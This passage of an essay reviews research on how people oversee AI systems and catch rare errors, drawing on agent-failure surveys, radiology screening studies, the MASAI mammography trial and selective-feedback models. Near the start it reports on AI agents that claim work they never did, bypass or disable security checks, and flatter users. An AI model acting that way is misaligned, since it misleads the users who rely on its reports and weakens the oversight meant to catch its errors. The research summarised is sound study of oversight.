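The people discussed so far had seen few failures or none. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), by Mittal, Neville and colleagues, found that people who had experienced a kind of failure took it less seriously than those who had not. The participants were 73 regular users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Drawing on Reddit posts, the paper lists 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, such as reporting work that they never did or bypassing a security control. Each participant read scenarios for five of these and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure.

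Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure they were rating. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.6 points less severe than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. They also thought the failure was easier to notice. Mittal and colleagues liken this to the gap between judging something from a description and judging it from experience. One participant had discarded an agent's changes and redone the fix by hand, but still rated the failure only slightly serious.

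Selection could produce the same pattern even if experience changed nobody's mind. The researchers deliberately recruited people who use agents heavily. Someone who gave up on agents after losing a week's work to one would not have been in the sample, which left people whose failures had been bearable. People can also report only the failures they noticed, and participants expected the most severe kinds to be the hardest to notice. A user who didn't notice that an agent had disabled a security check would have answered "not experienced" and rated the scenario by imagining it.

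The statistical model adjusts for differences between participants and between the 23 kinds of failure, so easy-going people and common mild failures do not fully explain the result. It cannot adjust for differences within a kind. For example, when an agent exceeds its instructions, one person may lose five minutes and another a day.

The lower ratings of seriousness may also be correct. People who had experienced a failure were more likely to propose practical remedies, such as rewording their instructions or checking the work by hand. If these remedies work, the failure is less serious for them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow people from their first day with an agent, including those who later quit. The study is decent evidence about how current users feel, but weak evidence that experiencing a failure makes people complacent.

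The study also found a gap between the failures people recalled and those they recognised, which is harder to explain by selection. Before seeing any scenarios, participants were asked to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the relevant sort, and together they covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, though 13 of the 16 people who later read about it recognised it from experience. Across the 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure had no relation to how many recognised it. A firm that asked its lawyers where the contract system goes wrong might therefore get a poor list, even from lawyers who had seen the errors.

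### What one error suggests about other cases

A user who notices and remembers an error on an amended contract might treat it as a fluke, as a sign that the system is weaker than they thought, or as a sign that it is weak on contracts of a certain kind. Only the last interpretation leads to local distrust. A user who concludes that the system is generally weak and checks more contracts at random will spend 98% of the extra effort outside the failure region.

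Often people conclude nothing. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left the estimate alone. The researchers then concentrated on pairs that were likelier to change minds, collected almost 19,000 responses, and trained a program to predict when people would revise. It put the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. (Both figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs, because the training data favoured pairs that change minds.)

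When people do generalise, they do so between questions that seem related to them. In the program's predictions, a wrong answer in chemistry makes people doubt the model on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't make them trust its arithmetic more. Difficulty matters as well. A right answer to a basic question about colour doesn't raise people's confidence in the model on hard chemistry, but a wrong answer lowers it.

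Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and so treat a failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability overall. They tested this with school mathematics problems, on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, either an easy or hard one, and estimated again. A failure on an easy problem lowered their estimates more than a failure on a hard one, but the difference was modest, at about five percentage points in the regression.

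A field experiment with a parenting chatbot found a similar pattern in people's behavior. Parents saw real answers that were useless because the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Some misunderstandings were ones a reasonable person might make, and others were bizarre. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. Trust fell 75% more after the bizarre misunderstandings than after the reasonable ones. Of the parents who saw bizarre misunderstandings, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

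Errors on amended contracts would probably look bizarre, because any lawyer knows that an amendment overrides the original clause. If Dreyfuss and Raux are right, a user who sees the system answer from the original clause will lower their opinion of the whole system, even though the error is a reason to distrust it only on the one contract in fifty that has been amended.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones, but mostly did not find this. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for success. The mean bid fell from 27 cents after one error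 to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Bids were only 6 cents lower after five errors in ten than after one. For someone who expected the tool to keep its observed success rate, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, which gave them a reason to bid low in every condition. Still, the small drop is consistent with an experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), where 240 people saw the correct answer after every trial but revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy only about half as much as Bayes' theorem would require.

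Easy errors mattered to Dreyfuss and Raux's participants but not to these bidders, perhaps partly because people's beliefs can change without their behaviour changing. In the diagram experiment, people's stated expectations of AI did fall more after easy errors, even though their bids did not. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the parents changed what they did as well as what they thought. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mind an odd pattern of errors less if they can see clearly what the pattern is. Their participants saw ten attempts arranged roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to see, whereas the mathematics participants saw one result. Familiarity with AI may also have mattered. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux collected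 their mathematics data in 2023, when many more people would have had as little exposure to AI.

Neither result shows whether people learned the region. Anthis and colleagues' main comparisons use average bids over all the new diagrams, so a participant who bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones could have the same average as one who noticed nothing.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, participants guessed how many another person or an AI system had got right, and two-thirds of them then learned the true score. The researchers analysed the guesses with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains scores by the person's ability and the problem's difficulty. They compared a model in which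 participants credit the AI with a single ability against one with a separate ability for each topic. The model with separate abilities predicted the guesses better, so people did form a view of where the AI was strong and weak.

Participants expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more closely related than a person's, but the actual scores were about equally related for both. After the first round with a low-scoring AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low on average. In the fourth and last round, their estimates were still too close to the AI's overall average.

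Dreyfuss and Raux gave people a simpler region to learn and more time to learn it. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for green. At the end, 55% of participants chose that policy, and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented the AI as a black box, without a human-like name and manner, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave the AI every problem.

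Most participants did learn to distrust the AI only on the kind of problem where it often failed, but they did so under conditions that few users have. Someone had already sorted the problems into the right two groups and coloured them, and the AI failed on a third of the blue ones. A user of the contract system has to think of treating amendments as a separate category, and then wait months for each error.

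The experiments also appear to disagree about how far beliefs spread. Vafa and colleagues found that most answers change no beliefs about other questions. But Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs carried over between tasks as different as checking grammar and planning a trip. A person who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next 3 to 4 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, which seems too strict, since doing well at one task is some evidence that the system is good. The two findings are compatible if each answer has an effect too small for people to report and the effects add up over ten trials. The mathematics problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's study were also much more alike than Vafa and colleagues' random pairs from 79 tasks, so people had more reason to generalise.

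Where people do generalise about a very accurate system, the larger danger is generalising from its successes, because users see little else. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports that participants in Vafa and colleagues' research were good at judging which related questions another human would get right, but much worse at judging this for a language model. In one example, people raised their expectations after seeing a model correctly track which football players had swapped positions, but the model then failed an almost identical question. Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well their performance matched what people would expect. GPT-4, the most capable, matched best when a user needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, but came last when the user required 99%, as someone would if mistakes were very serious. The margins were narrow and all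 eight models are now old, but the mechanism does not depend on the model. As a system answers more questions correctly, people become more confident in it, including on questions it will get wrong.

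## Why people overlook rare errors they could have caught

Even a user with accurate beliefs about a system can accept a visibly wrong answer. Some errors can't be detected from the output. Whether a person catches the others depends partly on how often errors occur. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a tumour in an X-ray or a weapon in a suitcase.

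### The same cancers, missed and found

About 0.3% of screening mammograms show cancer. To test whether this rarity leads radiologists to miss cancers, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. After another nine months, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw in that session showed cancer.

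The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine screening and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine screening, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

During routine screening, the radiologists might have required more evidence before reporting a cancer (a stricter criterion), or they might have been worse at telling cancers from normal tissue (lower sensitivity). False alarms help distinguish these explanations, because a stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as hits. The false-alarm rate was lower in routine screening (20%) than in the session (27%), which fits a stricter criterion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

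But the criterion may not explain everything. The rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in routine screening and 1.8 in the session. If only the criterion had changed, reducing false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, not 30%. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also interpret these results as a sign of lower sensitivity. With only 50 normal mammograms, though, the false-alarm rates are too imprecise to establish whether sensitivity differed.

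The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and would not be calling any woman back for tests. A false alarm had no consequences for patients, so the radiologists may have been more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic. A cleaner comparison would have been hard to arrange. Radiologists would have noticed if half their real patients had cancer, and a study session with cancer in 1% of cases would have required thousands of normal mammograms.

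### How accurate feedback can worsen detection

In the laboratory, researchers can vary how often targets appear while keeping everything else the same. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which 1–30% of images contained a target and searches in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, and their criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (g = −1.80). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, differed by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

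The shift was larger, by about one standard deviation, in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. These studies may have differed in other ways, but Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments that tested the effect of feedback directly. When people had to spot road hazards or identify cancerous blood cells, rarity made them stricter only if they received feedback.

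Accurate feedback can make people worse at finding rare targets. Suppose that 2% of images contain a target. Someone who never reports one will be told "correct" on 98% of the images. Each of those messages is accurate, and together they teach the person that targets are rare. Under the standard formula for setting a criterion, people should demand more evidence before reporting a target as targets become rarer. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this shift is reasonable, because it raises the share of all answers that are right even though it lowers the share of targets found. But if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the person should use the same criterion when 2% of images contain a target as they would when half do and the two errors are equally bad. Being told only "right" or "wrong" doesn't teach people how bad each error is.

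Without feedback, people who keep answering "nothing there" may start to doubt their idea of what a target looks like. In some classification tasks, this makes them more willing to call something a target as real targets become rarer, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

The figure of 1.8 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are more likely to be the cause, and publication bias probably wouldn't account for all of an effect this large. They also found about 140 comparisons that met their criteria but could use fewer than half, because the rest lacked the necessary data. The size of the feedback effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had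 targets in 2–5% of images, whereas the contract system is wrong on only 0.8% of contracts.

Summarising people's results after each block of images did not reliably enlarge the shift. Such summaries might therefore inform reviewers without making them stricter, but all six estimates came from one publication. Telling people the base rate, however, may be enough to make them miss more targets. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students knew how common these cells were in each block and received no feedback after the practice trials. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Telling reviewers that a system is 99.2% accurate gives them the same kind of information.

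### Moving the criterion back

Feedback can make people too strict about reporting a target, but it can also make them less strict. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the X-rays contained a target. People also searched ten bursts of 40 X-rays with feedback, spread among the others, and half of the X-rays in these bursts contained a target. The bursts kept people from missing a larger share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. But false alarms rose too, and sensitivity stayed about the same.

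*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that, of seven approaches tested in earlier research, only bursts of images in which targets were common improved the detection of rare targets. Making people respond more slowly did not help. Later studies found that bursts also improved sensitivity among airport screeners and cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so a reviewer would need bursts throughout the day.

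Epping and colleagues tested 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Of the remaining images, 20% showed a cancerous cell. When cancerous cells made up 50% of the feedback images throughout, instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

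Another approach is to let people be strict and correct their answers afterwards. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to adjust first each person's estimates and then the average of nine people's estimates. In one example, about three-quarters of the cells that the group had rated 29–43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous, so the second adjustment raised their probabilities above 50%. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, the adjusted averages missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for a majority vote on yes-or-no answers. The false-alarm rate was still only about 3%.

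People had therefore noticed signs of cancer in many of the cells they would have passed as healthy. A firm could similarly ask its lawyers how likely each answer is to be wrong and choose its own threshold for checking an answer again. It would need enough cases with known answers to make the adjustment, which is harder when errors are much rarer than one in five.

### From rare targets to rare AI errors

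Checking an AI system differs from searching luggage partly because a screener knows what a gun looks like, whereas the next AI error may look like none of the previous ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the problem.

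Asking people to be more vigilant would not stop them from overlooking an agent's rare errors, since the reviewers in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* were already checking. Reviewers also usually see the system's answer before forming their own, and can simply accept it.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people overlook more of a model's errors when the model is more accurate. Participants looked for a letter T among similar L-shapes in 120 images. A simulated model drew a box around any T it detected, and was right on between 50% and 95% of the images, depending on the group. Sometimes it drew a box around an L in an image that contained no T. People could catch this error just by looking at the letter in the box. Those with the 50% model caught nearly all such errors, while those with the 95% model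 caught significantly fewer. Nobody received feedback, so seeing a run of correct answers was apparently enough to make some people stop checking the boxes.

This is often called complacency, which means checking a reliable system less carefully than one should. The evidence from this experiment is weak, because each person with the 95% model saw only two boxed Ls in images without a T. A follow-up with 587 people gave mixed results. When boxed Ls were the model's only errors, on average the model's accuracy did not significantly affect how often people caught them. But 11 people accepted all or most of them with the 90% model, compared with 5 with the 70% model, in groups of about 30. When boxed Ls made up two-thirds of the errors and Ts the model had missed made up the rest, people caught more of the boxed Ls with the more accurate model. When most of the errors were missed Ts, people found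 fewer of those Ts with the more accurate model. Complacency therefore seems to depend on the kinds of errors people see as well as how many.

A user can trust a system too little overall, doubting many of its correct answers, and still accept the few wrong ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement warranted. In the first experiment with boxes, 98 of the 208 participants underestimated the model's accuracy and 42 overestimated it.

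*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) often comes up in discussions of human oversight, but its experiment does not isolate the effect of rarity. In it, 184 people could adjust predictions of students' mathematics scores. They changed 60% of the predictions with large errors and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the ones with large errors. These errors were common, since "large" meant the worst quarter. The participants were not passive, because they changed most of the predictions. They had the same facts about each student as the statistical model did, and probably could not tell a bad prediction from a good one. That is a problem of sensitivity, and a less strict criterion would only have led them to change more of the good predictions.

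*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the other experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. An error rate of 30% is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so rarity cannot explain why the radiologists followed the wrong suggestions.

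Wrong suggestions were even more common in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 questions about which it had low confidence. People still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right. People evidently follow bad advice even when it is frequent, and making it rarer can only make them more likely to follow it.

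### When the system stays silent

An aid that flags problems can also mislead people when it flags nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included far more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic.

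Designers can reduce this effect a little by changing the wording of the aid's advice. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 people look for simulated cancers in mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. A computer aid that was right on two-thirds of the images gave its advice in one of four ways. It labelled suspicious images either "Cancer Present" or the vaguer "Cancer Likely", and it either left the other images unlabelled or labelled them "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

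People generally relied too heavily on the aid, but its failures hurt their performance more when every image came with a message. An explicit all-clear seems to discourage searching more than no message does. People missed the fewest cancers overall when the aid said "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest, with no significant difference in false alarms. This is slightly surprising, because the definite wording also made people depend more on the aid. The participants were not radiologists, and no group worked without an aid, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four versions was better than no aid.

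An aid can cause people to overlook some errors and still be worth having. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading.

### A second reader

In double reading, two people check each case separately. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. If they overlook the same errors, the second reader catches nothing the first missed. When errors are rare, both readers require stronger evidence before reporting one, so their misses may well overlap. Chen and Howe cite laboratory evidence that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too, but Patterson and Kunar cite research supporting double reading and call it effective.

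Whether a second reader helps depends partly on how an organisation combines the two opinions. If one flag is enough to trigger a further check, a second reader can only increase the number of errors found, though false alarms also increase. A majority vote can miss more errors than a single reader would. In the experiment with 10% cancerous cells, the average student missed slightly more than half of them, and Epping and colleagues found that majority votes missed even more. When each voter is more likely than not to miss a target, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it.

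A person who checks an AI system's answer is also a second reader, but has already seen the first reader's opinion. Patterson and Kunar note that people in laboratory studies found the most cancers when they examined the image alone before turning on the computer aid. Doing the same for the contracts would mean having a lawyer answer each question before seeing the system's answer, which would lose most of the time the system saves.

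### Planting errors

Since real errors are rare, a firm could plant some, for financial as well as psychological reasons. Checking an answer takes work, and it changes the result only if the answer is wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero.

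In a simple example, catching a share e of the errors costs the reviewer e²/2 in effort. If the reviewer earns R for each correct final answer and the system's error rate is p, the reviewer does best to choose e = pR. To have half of the contract system's errors caught, a firm would have to pay 62.5 per contract, or 125 times the cost of a complete check. If the firm instead replaces 5% of the system's answers with wrong ones and pays a bonus of 10 for each one caught, the reviewer will still aim to catch half. The bonuses will cost an average of only 0.25 per contract. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell the planted errors from ordinary answers.

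Planted cases also make targets more frequent, but they may not make people better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe compared double reading with a system in which one person viewed each image and used the time saved to view extra images that always contained a target. The extra images came with feedback and raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people looked for blurry discs that resembled tumours. They probably found more discs with the extra images than under double reading, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and their ability to tell images with a disc from those without was about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students, and only seven pairs did the double reading in each experiment.

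The same trade-off would apply to contracts. The reviewer who knew only the system's overall accuracy caught about 6 of the 80 errors in 10,000 contracts. If the firm planted about 1,000 more errors, 10% of all answers would be wrong. After adjusting to that rate, this reviewer would catch about 37 of the 80 real errors but raise about 180 false alarms. The reviewer who knew about the amendments caught slightly more errors with only 11 false alarms.

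Planted errors can also measure how well people check. A firm that sees only a handful of real errors a year cannot tell how many its reviewers miss, but it can count how many planted ones they catch. Evans and colleagues suggest making inserted mammograms a routine form of quality control, although in their study this required fictitious patient records and a way to keep the results out of the official system. A firm could also use such a test to choose its reviewers. Peltier and Becker found that, among 141 students, those who searched well when half the images contained a target also tended to do well when only 10% did (correlation 0.67).

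The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In experiments that Chen and Howe describe, frequently showing people one kind of tool helped them find a rarer tool, but showing them water bottles in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. If a firm plants misspelt names, its reviewers may become good at finding those and still overlook amendments. If it spreads the planted errors evenly across all contracts, reviewers will also learn to expect the system's own errors to be spread evenly. The firm can plant errors where the system fails only if somebody already knows where that is.

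## Outcomes that arrive late or only for some decisions

A firm could find out where a system fails by checking how its past answers turned out. If the firm waits, it will eventually see the outcomes that are only late, but it will never see those that somebody's decision prevented.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the correct answer for each contract becomes known exactly two years after the system answers. A user who handles 50 contracts a month will have relied on the system 1,200 times by the time the first correct answer is known. About 24 of those contracts had been amended, and the system got about seven of them wrong.

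From then on, outcomes arrive as fast as contracts do, but they are harder to learn from. A lawyer who hears that a two-year-old answer was wrong has to work out what was different about that contract. After 1,200 more contracts the lawyer will remember little, and if nobody kept the file as the system received it, there may be no way to connect the error with its cause. (Prompt feedback is also one of the usual conditions for developing expert judgment.)

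Outcomes that arrive late also come from an older version of the system. If the vendor releases an update every six months, a two-year-old error came from a system four versions back. Recent results can also look too good because some errors have not yet been found. If errors came to light evenly over the two years, a firm that checked the past year's contracts today would know about only a quarter of the errors in them.

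### Missed cancers in a Swedish trial

When a radiologist overlooks a cancer on a mammogram, nobody knows at the time. The cancer may be found later as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next is due. Most women in Sweden are invited for screening every one and a half to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

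The Swedish MASAI trial, in which AI support helped radiologists find more cancers, randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The interim safety analysis that Sánchez describes covered the first 80,033 women and could compare only what screening had found. It could not show whether the AI was helping radiologists find slow-growing tumours while they missed more of the fast-growing ones.

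Answering that question took until January 2026, nearly five years after the first women enrolled. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Still, this is good evidence of safety on average, especially since the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

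Two years of follow-up was still too short to show every outcome. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference of 11. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, so most of those extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years without AI support. Some would probably have turned up at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers also plan to study the next screening round.

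The results are much less informative about particular kinds of cancer. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports 12 interval cancers with AI support and 16 without for triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type. With counts this small, the true ratio of cases with AI support to cases without could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.6. AI support might have prevented most of these interval cancers, or it might have increased their number by more than half. A trial of more than 100,000 women could therefore have missed a serious failure region.

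Researchers can also compare results only between groups they have recorded. The MASAI team could check women with extremely dense breasts, and found that AI-supported screening caught 71% of their cancers, compared with 60% under standard reading. But the trial had no data on race or ethnicity, and it used one AI system and mammography machines from one maker. An AI might also do worse in women who have had breast surgery. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 interval cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, found a median of 239 days after a clear screening. The AI tool had marked the right spot in only three. Because screening had already missed these cancers, they were probably hard to see, and the tool may miss a much smaller share of all cancers in such women.

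An interval cancer is not necessarily an error either, because the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers found no abnormality in 69% of them. If the same share applied to MASAI, only about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have been visible at screening. Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that a review of those cancers was still under way. False alarms can take even longer to confirm. For *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, researchers looked for mammograms that an AI had wrongly scored as high-risk. They accepted a woman as free of cancer only after two more clear screening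 rounds, which took up to six years.

### Running old cases through a new system

Researchers can test each new version of a system without waiting years for outcomes if they have kept old cases whose outcomes they know. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018 through versions 1.7 and 2.1 of one AI. Version 1.7 was the one used in MASAI, and version 2.1 had been available to clinics for about a year when the MASAI results came out.

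The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had found at screening, giving 93.5% of them the top risk score, up from 87.1%. Of the 200 interval cancers, the older version gave 90 the top score and the newer one 89. But 23 had moved up to the top score and 24 had dropped out of it, so a clinic that had learned which interval cancers the older version tended to flag would have been wrong about nearly a quarter of the 200. In a programme run like MASAI, each of the 24 would also have been read by one radiologist instead of two.

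Old cases can also suggest where an AI fails. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which a different AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those radiologists missed. This difference is a useful clue, but it comes from very few cases. Testing an AI on old cases also cannot show how radiologists would have reacted to its scores, so it was worth waiting for MASAI's results.

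### When the decision hides the outcome

In 1978, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in judgments that research shows to be poor. Part of their answer was that people's decisions determine which outcomes they see. An employer, for example, never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm and 700 of them would do the job well. A manager whose judgment is no better than chance hires 200 applicants.

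| | Would do well | Would do badly | Share who would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Rejected | 560 | 240 | 70% |

The manager sees only the first row, in which successes outnumber failures by more than two to one. They would have to compare it with the second row to discover that their judgment adds nothing. Training could easily make the record look even better. If it helps half of the 60 who would have done badly to do well, 85% of the people hired will succeed, and the manager may attribute this to their own judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, report that their formal model of this process produced lasting overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

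A reviewer who approved the contract system's answers at random would have an even better record.

Selective feedback also biases algorithms. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. Suppose 40% of defendants with a certain record would fail to return, but the judge releases only those with steady jobs, of whom 10% fail. If the data do not include job status, an algorithm trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with that record.

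Statisticians can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it has too few of. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such methods often fail here, even when the data include everything the judge knew. One reason is that a judge may never release certain kinds of defendant, so the sample has no cases of those kinds to weight.

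People can learn well from selective feedback. *Constructivist Coding* reports an experiment in which people who had learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse afterwards. They seem to have filled in the missing outcomes from their general knowledge of the task, which works if that knowledge is right. A lawyer who assumes that the unchecked answers were correct also fills in missing outcomes, but will be wrong about amended contracts.

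The computer scientists Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied one-sided feedback mathematically in a model they called "apple tasting". A learner has to accept or reject each apple, and it only finds out whether an apple was good if it accepts it. If the learner wrongly decides that green apples are bad, it will reject them all and never discover its mistake.

The obvious remedy is to taste some of the apples that look bad, and a rough calculation shows how many mistakes the learner may then make. Suppose it would make M mistakes before mastering the task if it had full feedback. With one-sided feedback, it tastes a random share q of the apples it would otherwise reject. It then discovers each wrong rejection with probability q, so it may make about M/q mistakes before it has learned enough. Over T apples, it also tastes up to qT bad ones, which count as mistakes too. The total, M/q + qT,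 is smallest when q = √(M/T). If M is 10 and T is 10,000, the learner should taste about 3% of the apples it would reject, and may make about 630 mistakes instead of 10.

### Trust and distrust that never meet the evidence

Clients test only some of the contract system's answers. In 10,000 contracts, the system gets about 60 amended ones wrong. Suppose it wrongly answers that the client may leave in half of these, and that the client may not in the other half. If one in five clients wrongly told they may leave tries to do so, the other party will object and six errors will come to light. Clients wrongly told they may not leave will stay, and nobody will discover those 30 errors.

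The firm's records would then show an error rate of 3% on amended contracts instead of 30%, so its lawyers would keep accepting the answers. The lawyers might also misjudge where the system fails, because all six known errors involve amendments that removed a right to leave, which makes the system look reliable on amendments that granted one.

Distrust can last just as long for the opposite reason. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed the hot stove effect as another explanation for behaviour that people usually put down to a dislike of risk or change. They named it after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on a cold one. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, by Denrell, explains that people keep choosing an option they overrate, so experience corrects the mistake, but they avoid an option they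 underrate and get no more evidence about it. Denrell shows that the bias does not require complete avoidance, because choosing an option less often also means learning less about it.

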